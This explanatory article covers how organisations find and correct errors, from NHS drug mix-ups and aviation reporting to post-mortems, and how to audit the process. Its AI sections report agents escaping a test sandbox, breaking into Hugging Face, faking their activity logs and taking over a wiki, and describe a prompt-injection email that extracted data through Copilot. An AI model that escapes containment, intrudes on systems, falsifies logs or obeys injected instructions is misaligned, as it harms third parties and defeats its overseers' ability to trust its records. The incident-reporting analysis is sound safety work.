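# How organisations find and correct their own errors, and how to audit whether the process works

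## What it takes for an organisation to correct an error

Organisational error correction is the process by which a company, hospital, public agency or laboratory finds out that something it does or believes is wrong, and changes it. Management scholars usually treat it as part of organisational learning, and much of the practical knowledge comes from fields where mistakes can kill people, such as aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Error correction relies on a few routines. Staff report problems through a dedicated channel. After something goes wrong, a team holds a post-mortem, a structured review of what happened, why, and what to change (hospitals often call it a root cause analysis). A red team attacks a plan, system or belief to find its faults before others do. Independent reviewers examine work done by people they do not answer to. Forecasters assign probabilities to future events,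 and someone later scores the forecasts against what happened.

An organisation can have several of these routines and still keep making an error that its own staff have described in print, as the British National Health Service (NHS) did for years with one type of injection.

### A repeated injection error

Vincristine is a cancer drug that doctors inject into a vein. It almost always kills if it is injected into the spine. Leukaemia patients often receive it in the same course of treatment as methotrexate, which is injected into the spine, so the two syringes can end up side by side. The Department of Health's *An organisation with a memory* (2000) counted 13 accidents since 1985 in which someone injected a drug into the spine by mistake. Twelve involved vincristine or a close chemical relative, and at least ten of those twelve patients died. The true number may be higher, because nobody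 kept a central record.

The hazard was publicly known. The data sheet for one brand carried boxed warnings in three places, and the wrapper on a prepared syringe was labelled "Fatal if given intrathecally", meaning into the spinal fluid. Medical journals had published the cases. After a death in London in 1997, prosecutors charged the doctors with manslaughter but later dropped the charges, and the press covered the story widely. The Committee on Safety of Medicines received a report of another death the following year.

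In January 2001, months after the expert group published its findings, doctors in Nottingham made the same mistake with a teenager named Wayne Jowett, who died the following month. Toft (2001), in *External Inquiry into the adverse incident that occurred at Queen's Medical Centre*, attributed the death to a failure of the hospital's whole system, both people and equipment, and made 48 recommendations. Coombes (2012), in *Death of teenager from a drug error a decade ago*, reported that the UK had recorded no serious case since, and gave much of the credit to new connectors that prevent a drug meant for a vein from being injected into the spine. The earlier count was almost one case a year, so an eleven-year gap is unlikely to be luck. It is harder to say how much of the gap the connectors explain, because the NHS had several initiatives under way. Noble and Donaldson, in *The quest to eliminate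 intrathecal vincristine errors*, reviewed the whole history and called the problem "intractable for nearly 40 years".

### The six steps of the loop

For an organisation to correct an error, someone has to notice it, report it, analyse it, decide what to do, make the change and check that the change worked. These six steps form an error-correction loop, because checking is also a way of noticing the next error.

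| Step | What has to happen | Practices that serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Someone recognises that something is wrong | Red teams, independent review, scored forecasts |
| Reported | That person tells someone who can record it and pass it on | Reporting channels |
| Analysed | People work out the causes, including those behind the last human slip | Post-mortems, independent review |
| Decided on | Someone with authority chooses a corrective action, or accepts the risk | Post-mortems and independent review, by recommendation only |
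| Fixed | Someone makes the change where the work is done | None directly |
| Checked | Someone confirms that the change is in place and that the error has stopped | Independent review, repeat red-team attacks, scored forecasts |

Most of the practices are in the top half of the table. A post-mortem team can recommend a new connector, but a manager with a budget has to buy it and the staff on a ward have to start using it. Similarly, the literature on learning from incidents covers the analysis step more often than any other, according to OSHwiki, the online encyclopaedia of the EU's workplace safety agency.

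In the vincristine case, the early steps went fairly well. The deaths were hard to overlook, and doctors wrote up the cases and understood the circumstances. The chosen remedy was a printed warning, which manufacturers added. But without a central count, the health service had no reliable way to tell that the warnings were failing.

Correction can also fail at other stages. In September 2026 a public inquiry into the deaths of babies at an English hospital concluded that three of them might have survived if managers and doctors had acted on concerns about the nurse Lucy Letby (Patient Safety Learning, *Ministers vow sweeping NHS changes after ‘devastating’ report on Lucy Letby hospital*, 2026). People had noticed a problem and raised it, but no decision to act followed. The Department of Health describes a case that failed at the repair. A curtain rail on a psychiatric ward gave way under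 a patient's weight, which saved the patient's life. Someone then repaired the rail incorrectly, so it did not give way the next time and another patient died.

### Incidents, near misses, findings and repeat errors

Anyone who wants to count what gets through the loop needs a few fixed terms. An *incident* is an event in which something went wrong and caused harm or loss, or broke a limit the organisation had set. One NHS patient died on the operating table because staff washed out her urinary tract with plain water when they should have used a special fluid. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm and did not, through luck or a late safeguard. A few months after that death, staff at a hospital 30 miles away almost made the same mistake, and someone spotted it before the water reached the patient. (Usage varies, and some safety researchers count near misses as incidents.)

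A *finding* is a recorded statement, from any source, that something is wrong. In the early 1970s, bed linen caught fire on a sleeper train from Glasgow to London, and an inquiry warned British Rail that linen left against a heater was dangerous. A *repeat error* is a new event with a cause the organisation had already identified. In July 1978, linen stored against an electric heater set fire to a sleeping car at Taunton, in the south-west of England, and 12 passengers died. The region that ran the Taunton train used steam heating when the inquiry gave its warning, so apparently nobody passed the warning on to that region. When the region later converted its cars to electric heating, nobody thought of the earlier finding.

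A repeat error is stronger evidence about an organisation than a first error, which may have been a surprise. When an error recurs from a known cause, some step of the correction loop failed after the organisation had the knowledge it needed.

### Why the weakest step governs the result

An organisation corrects an error only if all six steps work, so the success rates multiply. If each step works 90 percent of the time, the organisation corrects 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53 percent, of its errors. If one step falls to 30 percent and the others stay at 90, it corrects 18 percent.

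What the organisation should do next depends on which step is weakest. Perfecting one of the five good steps raises the result from 18 to 20 percent. Perfecting all five raises it to 30 percent, the most it can reach unless the weak step improves. Raising the weak step from 30 to 60 percent doubles the result to 35 percent. A hospital that already investigates well but rarely acts on its investigations will therefore gain little from a better method of investigation.

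The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so that passing one step does not change an error's chance of passing the next. In practice it often does, because some errors are more likely to pass every step. A death reported in the newspapers, for example, has a better chance at each step than a mislabelled form. If the same errors tend to pass every step, more are corrected than the product suggests, up to 90 percent in the even case and 30 percent in the case with one weak step. If each step loses different errors, fewer are corrected, 40 percent in the even case and possibly none in the other. Under any of these assumptions, the share of errors corrected cannot exceed the share that passes the weakest step. An auditor can avoid the assumption by measuring each step only on the errors that reached it, since those rates multiply to give the exact share corrected.

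A US government review measured part of the loop. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the federal health department asked hospitals how they had handled cases of harm that its own reviewers had identified among patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the hospitals' systems had captured 94 of 266 harm events, or 35 percent. They had missed 49 percent, and the rest were unclear. The inspectors had enough information to follow up 48 of the captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these, and 11 of the investigations led to some improvement.

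Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that about 8 percent of harm events led to a change, or 12 percent if the hospitals captured all the unclear ones. The estimate assumes that the 48 events resemble the other captured ones, and it doesn't measure whether the changes worked. Not every harm event should lead to a change, because some harm is a known complication of treatment that nobody could have prevented. Hospitals often gave that as their reason for not investigating, though a hospital that defines harm narrowly will also find little to investigate.

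The American losses came early, with only about a third of events getting through each of the capture and investigation stages, while nearly two thirds of investigations produced a change. The Department of Health had located the failure later, when an organisation has to carry out a lesson and make the change last. It had many examples of what it called "passive learning", in which people draw a lesson but do not apply it. But it collected cases in which somebody had already drawn the right lesson, which excluded errors that nobody ever noticed.

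Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, also found the weakness late in the process. They divided the process into eleven steps in four stages, from reporting an incident to evaluating the response, and asked Dutch safety professionals how well each step worked in their own organisations. Using 303 complete responses from seven sectors, they multiplied the success rates of successive stages, much as in the calculation above, and found that organisations made least use of what they could learn at the evaluation stage. These results are based on opinions, and safety officers are badly placed to judge how many incidents are never reported to them. The product also depends on the number of steps. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, the overall success rate is 31 percent with eleven steps and 53 percent with six. The product is therefore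 useful for comparing steps within one organisation but means little as a score. These sources also disagree about which step is usually weakest, which is a good reason for an organisation to measure its own.

### Single-loop and double-loop learning

An organisation can complete all six steps and still correct the wrong thing. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) defines learning as identifying and correcting errors, and uses a thermostat to explain two kinds of learning, a distinction Chris Argyris had developed with Donald Schön. A thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit turns the heat on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. This is single-loop learning, which changes the action but not the goal. Double-loop learning begins when someone asks whether 68 is the right setting, or whether heating the room is the right aim.

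Most corrections need only the single loop, and an organisation that reopened its basic aims after every late delivery would get little done. But the single loop cannot correct a mistaken assumption. Each new warning on a vincristine syringe corrected an action but left in place the assumption that a sufficiently warned doctor would not make the mistake. The connector was designed on the assumption that sooner or later somebody will fail to read the label. By one estimate that the Department of Health quotes, a 600-bed teaching hospital that gets 99.9 percent of its drug ordering, dispensing and administration right will still make 4,000 drug errors a year, which supports the second assumption.

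Advice on how babies should sleep changed in the same way. In the 1970s and 1980s, British health professionals told parents to lay babies on their fronts because they thought a baby on its back might choke on regurgitated milk. Following this advice carefully would not have exposed the fault in it. Research from several countries found fewer cot deaths among babies who slept on their backs, and work in Bristol published in 1990 confirmed this. An expert group reviewed the evidence in October 1991, and a national campaign reversed the advice that December. Cot deaths halved over the following years. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but in Bristol, where staff had begun to discourage front-sleeping in 1989, the rate fell before the national campaign began.

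This kind of correction is uncommon because, Argyris thought, organisations suppress it, mostly without meaning to. Questioning a policy is likely to get some person or department into trouble, and in his account most managers try to win and stay in control, whatever they say about openness. Their subordinates learn to withhold or doctor bad news. At a large newspaper he describes, the top managers competed bitterly with one another, and most of them insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would solve the problem. A year after they had both, some errors had gone, but the harder ones were now hidden inside the new financial system, and the rivalry was more difficult to discuss than before. The example illustrates his theory but is a weak test of it, because it is a single case reported by Argyris, who was the newspaper's adviser and had predicted the outcome.

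In practice, it is hard to tell which kind of correction an error needs. Drupsteen and colleagues link the two loops to two checks: whether people carried out the agreed action, and whether it worked. The second check falls short of double-loop learning as Argyris meant it, because a manager can find that a fix has failed and order more of it. At one NHS psychiatric unit, managers responded to violence on the ward with more locks and a new seclusion room. This made matters worse, because the violence came from a collapse in the standard of care. Still, the failure of a properly executed fix is about the clearest sign an organisation gets that it needs to re-examine the assumption behind the fix.

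### Whether a practice works, and whether practices connect

A reader who has to run or judge these practices may want to know whether a given practice does its own job, or whether knowledge passes between the practices and on to the people who decide. Evidence on one question is of little use in answering the other. Researchers can study the first question by comparing results with and without a practice, to see, for example, whether post-mortems find true causes or red teams find faults that others miss. The second question depends on handoffs, the points where a finding has to move from one person, team or practice to the next. Testing these means following particular findings from where someone recorded them to the decisions they should have changed.

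The inquiry into the Glasgow train fire correctly identified the danger five years before the Taunton fire, but the handoff failed. A boy who died of a vincristine injection in 1997 was in a hospital that already required staff to keep vincristine and methotrexate apart at all times to prevent a mix-up. Because the cancer ward was full, he was on a general ward, where the staff had never heard of the rule. A housekeeper brought both drugs up together and told the staff that both were to go to the operating theatre.

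## Getting problems reported

In the US inspector general's study, hospitals' own systems missed about half of the harm events that outside reviewers identified. Even good investigators could do nothing about the missed events. Whether staff report a problem depends partly on how the reporting channel is designed and partly on what they expect to happen to them afterwards. Civil aviation has worked on both for fifty years.

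### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely descend. Some weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn pilots at other airlines.

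The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA, the space agency, collect the reports instead, because NASA has no power over pilots. The scheme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file a report with NASA. The reporter's name and contact details go on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's analysts read the report, telephone the reporter if they have questions, and then send the strip back without keeping a copy. The rest of the report can go into a public database, and if a hazard looks urgent, the analysts alert the FAA or whoever else can remove it. In return, according to a summary by the website TinyFish, the FAA waives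 fines for inadvertent violations that the pilot reports within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year through ASRS, many of them about events that harmed nobody and that the authorities might otherwise never have heard of. Because pilots choose what to report, the number of reports about a problem can't be used to measure how common it is. Nobody can say how many accidents ASRS has prevented either, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period.

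### What a reporting channel has to settle

An organisation must first decide what people have to report. A compulsory rule needs a threshold that staff can apply without much argument, so such rules tend to be based on visible harm. That leaves out near misses, which are more common than accidents and let people learn without the harm an accident causes. American aviation has both compulsory and voluntary reporting: operators must notify investigators of accidents, while the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts voluntary reports of the rest. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, AI practitioners had not agreed on what an "incident" was. The review, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the level of harm and the type of incident as separate design choices, and its own definition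 of an incident includes near misses.

Organisations also have to decide whether reports should be anonymous. Anonymity protects reporters but usually prevents the analyst from asking them follow-up questions. ASRS avoids this problem by keeping the reporter's name for a short time and then returning it. Software now offers another way. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff can use an "Integrity Line" that lets the compliance team question a reporter without learning who they are. This works less well in a small team, where the facts of a case may be enough to identify the reporter.

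Protection from punishment works best when people can check whether it applies before they report. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude can check whether the FAA's terms cover the mistake. OpenAI prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, which covers more cases but leaves more to the judgement of the company's managers. Ideally, the person who reads the reports understands the work and cannot punish the reporter, but a line manager usually meets only the first condition and a distant compliance office only the second.

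Finally, the reporter needs an answer. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. For a concern about AI safety, it sets no deadline and promises only to tell the reporter when the review has ended. Safety concerns can take longer to settle than misconduct reports, but they can be acknowledged just as quickly, and people who hear nothing are likely to conclude that reporting is a waste of time.

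### Why people who see a problem keep quiet

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson, a management scholar at Harvard, tested whether better-run hospital teams make fewer drug errors. She compared staff surveys on leadership and teamwork with the number of drug errors researchers had detected in eight nursing units at two hospitals. The units with better leadership had more detected errors. Her explanation was that nurses in those units were more willing to talk about mistakes, so more mistakes were discovered. To check this, she sent in an observer who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by detected errors.

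The study covered only eight units and did not measure how many errors actually occurred, so it cannot show that the open units were safer. But an executive who ranked the units by recorded errors could have rewarded the one with the most fearful staff. Edmondson later popularised the term *psychological safety* for a shared belief within a team that members can admit a mistake or ask an awkward question without being humiliated or punished.

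Many hospital staff fear that their mistakes will be held against them. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (Paradiso, 2022) cites a 2021 survey database covering 191,977 staff at 320 American hospitals. More than 45 percent felt that their mistakes counted against them, and more than 59 percent worried that a mistake would stay in their personnel file. The hospitals chose to contribute their results, so the figures may not represent the whole country. They also predate the conviction of RaDonda Vaught, a Tennessee nurse, for criminally negligent homicide. Vaught gave a patient the wrong drug in 2017 and reported it herself after the patient died. Her employer fired her, and she lost her licence. Paradiso writes that the hospital had failed to report the fatal incident.

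Fear only partly explains why people don't report problems. *A medical department with memory* (Cohen and Patel, 2021) cites a 2015 study in which Hewitt and Chreim found that most health workers "fix and forget" the problems they meet. They interviewed 40 practitioners at a Canadian hospital about problems they could solve on the spot. Some thought a near miss was not worth reporting because the patient came to no harm. Others saw the problem as a one-off, or as too routine to mention. If a nurse replaces a missing label without reporting it, the pharmacy never finds out that it keeps leaving labels off. A promise of immunity would not change this behaviour, because these people were not hiding anything. A quicker form might help, or evidence that someone had acted on the last report.

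People also misread near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to judge a fictional manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft under time pressure. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions. In the first, the mission succeeded. In the second, a design flaw caused a problem and the craft survived only because the sun happened to be in the right place. In the third, the same flaw destroyed the craft. Participants rated the manager in the near miss about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded, and well above the one who lost the craft.

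In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew of earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who did not. This happened even when the stated odds of failure stayed the same, so participants apparently felt safer without any evidence that the danger was smaller. These were short exercises with invented managers, and a real engineer who had just watched a spacecraft almost fail might react differently. Still, the experiments suggest that asking staff to report "problems" will miss many near misses, because the people involved saw them as successes. It may work better to list specific events that staff should always report, such as the activation of a safeguard or the crossing of a limit without harm.

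### Reading a rising count

The number of reports is hard to interpret because it depends on both how many errors happen and what share of them staff report. Suppose a hospital's reports rise from 40 to 60 a month. This could mean that staff now report 60 percent of 100 monthly errors instead of 40 percent, which is an improvement, or that they still report 40 percent but errors have risen from 100 to 150, which means the hospital has become more dangerous.

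The best way to tell whether a rise in reports reflects more harm or more reporting is to count harm in a way that doesn't depend on staff reporting it, such as having outsiders review a sample of patient records. If that count stays steady while reports rise, staff are reporting more of what happens. The mix of reports is easier to check. Deaths and serious injuries are difficult to conceal, so a rise confined to near misses and minor slips is probably good news, but a rise that includes serious harm probably isn't. An auditor should also check for other explanations, such as more patients, a new form or a wider definition of an error.

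It also helps to know who is reporting. If a rise in reports comes from a single ward, it shows little about the rest of the hospital. In companies, a growing share of anonymous reports can be a warning. Keating (2026), in *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore*, links the current growth to job insecurity and fear of retaliation. This is a commentator's opinion, and a new anonymous line will raise the share even if staff are no more afraid. But if named reports fall while anonymous ones rise, staff may still trust the channel to pass on a report without trusting the organisation with their names.

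The same caution applies to comparisons between AI companies. In July 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped from a test environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Other developers might have had no such escapes, or might not have noticed or disclosed them, so ranking companies by disclosed incidents would have penalised OpenAI and Anthropic for disclosing theirs.

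### Formal channels for disagreement

Ordinary incident forms are poorly suited to disagreements about a decision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees file a *differing professional opinion*, a written objection to an official position. A senior manager appoints a small panel of staff who did not take part in the decision, including one chosen from a list the objector proposes. The panel examines the argument and reports to the manager, who rules on the objection in writing. The objector can then appeal to the top of the agency.

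Michael Peck, a former NRC senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that new evidence about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant was operating outside the terms of its licence. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014. He still got a technical answer from people who had not made the original decision, and a record that others could examine later.

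A high rejection rate does not show whether a channel like this works, because the objections may be weak or the managers may not be listening. In surveys about whether NRC staff trust the procedure, some employees have said they fear for their careers if they use it. Those answers do not establish that anyone suffered, but the fear alone is enough to stop people from filing. A better evaluation would follow the appraisals and promotions of people who had filed, and would review the rejected objections some years later to see which had turned out to be right.

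OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns demands less of the company. Compliance staff consult relevant experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders or to the board's safety committee. Its stated goal is to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, whereas an NRC panel has to address whether the objector is correct. OpenAI also says the process is not a formal investigation. An employee could therefore complete it and learn only that the right executives had considered the concern.

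### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI later stood by this account on X.

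The three deny that they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Korbak had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to Koch, Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni recalls hearing that the company had lost trust in him for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers and openly criticise OpenAI. They also complain that the company has not published evidence for its version, and outsiders cannot tell who is right without it.

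In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. This could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, because colleagues react to what they believe happened. OpenAI could partly test the claim by comparing the number of safety concerns that staff raised under their own names before and after October, and an outsider could survey the staff anonymously. A drop in named concerns would support the claim but not prove it, since there may also have been fewer problems to report.

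The company's written rules protect staff who report to regulators, legislators and other public authorities, but list unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. A private evaluator is not a public authority, so a researcher who talks to one needs permission and may not know what it covers. California law gives AI workers some protection when they believe in good faith that they have information about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the state's AI law, but many useful conversations with an evaluator would not meet that standard.

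### Duties to report outside the firm

The evaluator was investigating an incident from the summer. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off, when AI agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI disclosed anything.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". Jonathan Snow, an official from that office, said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. The law mainly covers events that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the hack did neither.

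The law also covers a model that deceives its developer in dangerous ways, but it exempts deception during a test designed to bring it out. Whether the exemption applies here is debatable, because OpenAI was testing hacking, and the deception investigators found was that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is a matter of judgement. Developers must report qualifying incidents to the state, but they have no duty to tell the public. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the same hack in November, alleging inadequate safeguards. New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

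The European Union sets a lower bar. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show they comply, adds deadlines. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm, counted from when they become aware of it. OpenAI has signed the code, and it notified the EU about Hugging Face.

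The company was slower to disclose another case, in which its agents took over a German-language wiki in May. It had apparently filed the case as a research finding, and it said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what its developers intend. The Next Web replied that the company had signed such a standard. Staff who see an event as research may never think to check the deadline for reporting incidents.

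On 16 September OpenAI adopted its own voluntary standard. Any employee can flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The company will publish a case within six business days if it is "ready for disclosure" and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer. An employee who wants to disclose a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

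| | California (SB 53) | EU code of practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, some deception by models | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches | Misalignment, even when its importance is uncertain |
| Deadline | 15 days | 5 days for a serious breach, 15 for serious harm | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases |
| Who receives the report | A state office | EU authorities | The public |
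| Force | Law | Voluntary code supporting a binding law | Voluntary |

OpenAI's standard is the widest of the three and the only one that informs the public. If its deadlines run from the day the company sorts a case into a category, they leave out the time it took anyone to notice the problem. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the first six reports as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about eleven months before publication. If both are right, at least one case went unnoticed for months. An outsider checking the framework should therefore ask when each event happened, when someone first flagged it, and when the company published it.

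Two days later the research institute GovAI published seven recommendations for governments. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* proposes that they should:

1. extend compulsory reporting to near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an AI agent's actions to their source;
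5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. pilot "safe harbour" arrangements that reward early and candid reports;
7. make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would close the gap the Hugging Face case exposed in California. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53. But compulsory reporting of near misses is hard to enforce, because a regulator seldom learns of the ones a company leaves out. A safe harbour could help with this, as the FAA's waiver does for pilots.

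The comparison with aviation has limits. The waiver protects an individual who made a slip, while an AI developer would seek protection for a system it designed and profits from. The FAA also gives no protection for accidents, so a safe harbour on the same terms would cover a developer whose agent escaped from a test and affected nothing, but probably not one whose agent broke into another company.

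## Investigating an incident: the post-mortem

An incident report usually describes what one person saw, so a post-mortem has to establish what else happened, in what order, and what made it possible.

Post-mortems vary a good deal. *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill*, a study of post-mortems in software companies, describes a typical one as an hour-long meeting a few days after the incident, with more managers present if the failure was expensive. People go over what happened, and with ten minutes left, someone may ask how to make sure it never happens again. Hospital investigations are slower. *The problem with root cause analysis*, by Peerally and colleagues, gives the official time limits at the time as 60 days in the UK and 45 in the US. But a good review of either kind follows much the same steps.

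### Gathering the evidence

An organisation should decide in advance which events trigger a review. If managers decide case by case, they will be tempted to skip embarrassing events and near misses. In *Debriefs* (2018), Allen, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues describe how hospital staff hold a "post-fall huddle" after a patient falls, and how fire services increasingly encourage crews to hold a short review after every call. Nobody could run a full investigation that often, so most organisations need short reviews for routine events and full investigations for serious harm, near misses that could have killed someone, and repeat errors.

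Investigators should first preserve the evidence, because repairs and routine deletion can destroy it. Restarting a server may wipe the memory that showed why it failed, and many systems delete their logs after a few weeks. A hospital team should keep the equipment involved and its packaging, along with the patient's notes and the staff rota.

When an incident involves an AI agent, investigators need a record of everything the agent read as well as what it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which testers extracted a user's sensitive information by sending an email that contained malicious instructions. Without a record of that email, an investigator could see that the agent leaked data but not why. The agent must also be unable to alter the records, because agents can fake them, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face break-in.

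The team then builds a timeline. Each entry needs a time, an event and a source. Where two sources disagree, the timeline should show both versions. It also helps to note what each person could see or hear at the time, such as which alarms were sounding.

A timeline shows events well but is poor at showing conditions that lasted for months. In one case from the software study, a security engineer disabled some options in a networking library used across the company. Some days later, another team released a new version of its service and caused an outage. A timeline would show both changes, but it could easily miss that the security team had no data on which versions of the library other teams were using, because that gap had no date. After the review, the company began tracking the versions, and the security team started talking to the teams that still used old ones.

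Interviews can fill some of these gaps. Investigators should interview people separately and soon, before a group meeting leads everyone to tell the same story. It usually works best to let each person give a full account without interruption, then return to the important moments and ask what they noticed and what they expected to happen. "Why didn't you check the label?" is a poor question because it prompts people to defend themselves.

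Peerally and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries use expert investigators trained in cognitive interviewing, which helps witnesses remember an event by asking them to picture its setting. Hospitals typically leave investigations to local staff, who may have to question their own colleagues or superiors. Hospitals also vary widely in how much they involve patients and relatives, who may have noticed things the staff missed.

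### What people knew at the time

Everyone in the review already knows how the incident ended, which makes them prone to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. A warning that arrived among fifty other messages now looks like the only one that mattered. People also judge a decision by its result, as Dillon and Tinsley's participants did with the spacecraft manager.

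Investigators can guard against hindsight by writing two accounts of each important decision, since a warning alone is unlikely to be enough. The first account contains only what the person knew at the time and what else demanded their attention. The second adds what the investigators learned afterwards. Any criticism of the decision has to rest on the first account. With hindsight, the security engineer should have asked which teams still needed the disabled options, but nobody at the company had the data to answer that question.

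Investigators should also find out how often people made the same choice without causing harm. If most nurses on a ward skip a check when they are busy, the nurse who skipped it on the day of the accident was behaving normally, and the investigators have to explain why skipping it is common. If only one nurse ever skipped it, the explanation may be more specific to that nurse.

### Contributing causes and the "root cause"

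A contributing cause is an action or condition that made the event more likely or more harmful. Most incidents have several. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives an example in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Its engineers invented a company for a model to attack, and the name matched a real domain. Irregular normally checks for this, but the domain was obscure and the initial review missed it. An investigator could stop at the engineers' choice of name, or at the failed check, and never ask whether a model under test should be able to reach real domains.

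A contributing cause need not be a mistake. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do. Those conditions probably contributed to the incident, but the institute had a reason for accepting them.

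The investigators should also ask why existing safeguards gave no warning. In an assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that it "could not identify a single root cause", but it found that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It then added new tests, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

The name "root cause analysis" suggests that an incident has a single cause. Peerally and colleagues argue that this encourages investigators to produce a simple chain of events, and that the "five whys" technique makes the problem worse. In five whys, a team asks why something happened, then asks why about each answer, for about five rounds.

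In one example, a hospital surgical team put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a routine cataract operation. Staff noticed soon afterwards and safely repeated the operation. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the room. An assistant had brought the wrong one and the surgeon had brought the other. The double check that should have caught the mix-up had failed.

Here is how five whys might go. The first two answers come from the investigation, and the rest are guesses of a kind that teams often make:

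1. Why did the patient get the wrong lens? There were two in the room, and the team used the one the assistant had brought.
2. Why did nobody stop this? The double check failed.
3. Why did it fail? Staff did not do it carefully enough.
4. Why not? They did not realise how important it was.
5. Why not? Nobody had trained them properly or made one person responsible.

The hospital's real action plan would fit this chain well. It included a new protocol stressing the surgeon's personal responsibility for selecting the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital put the wrong lens into another patient, and this time the surgeon had chosen the lens.

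A broader analysis would start from the same facts but follow several lines of inquiry at once.

| Part of the process | What the investigators knew | What they could ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the lens | Two people each brought one | Why did both of them do it, and who normally does? |
| Choosing the lens | They brought different lenses | What information did each person use, and was it easy to misread? |
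| Checking the lens | The double check failed | How often do staff do it in full, and does the second person look independently? |
| Implanting the lens | Nobody recognised the wrong one | Can staff tell two lenses apart at the operating table? |
| Discovering the error | Staff noticed soon after the operation | What gave it away, and could they have seen it earlier? |

The question about choosing the lens matters most here because it allows for a surgeon making the wrong choice. The hospital's plan relied more heavily on the surgeon and did little to guard against the surgeon's mistakes. A better analysis still might not have prevented the second error, since the hospital could have asked every question in the table and then chosen a weak fix, such as putting up a poster.

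Five whys is quick, almost anyone can use it, and it discourages a team from accepting the first explanation it hears. It may be all a team needs for a simple mechanical fault. For anything more complicated, a team can reduce the risk of a wrong or incomplete explanation by looking for at least two answers to each "why" and asking for evidence for both.

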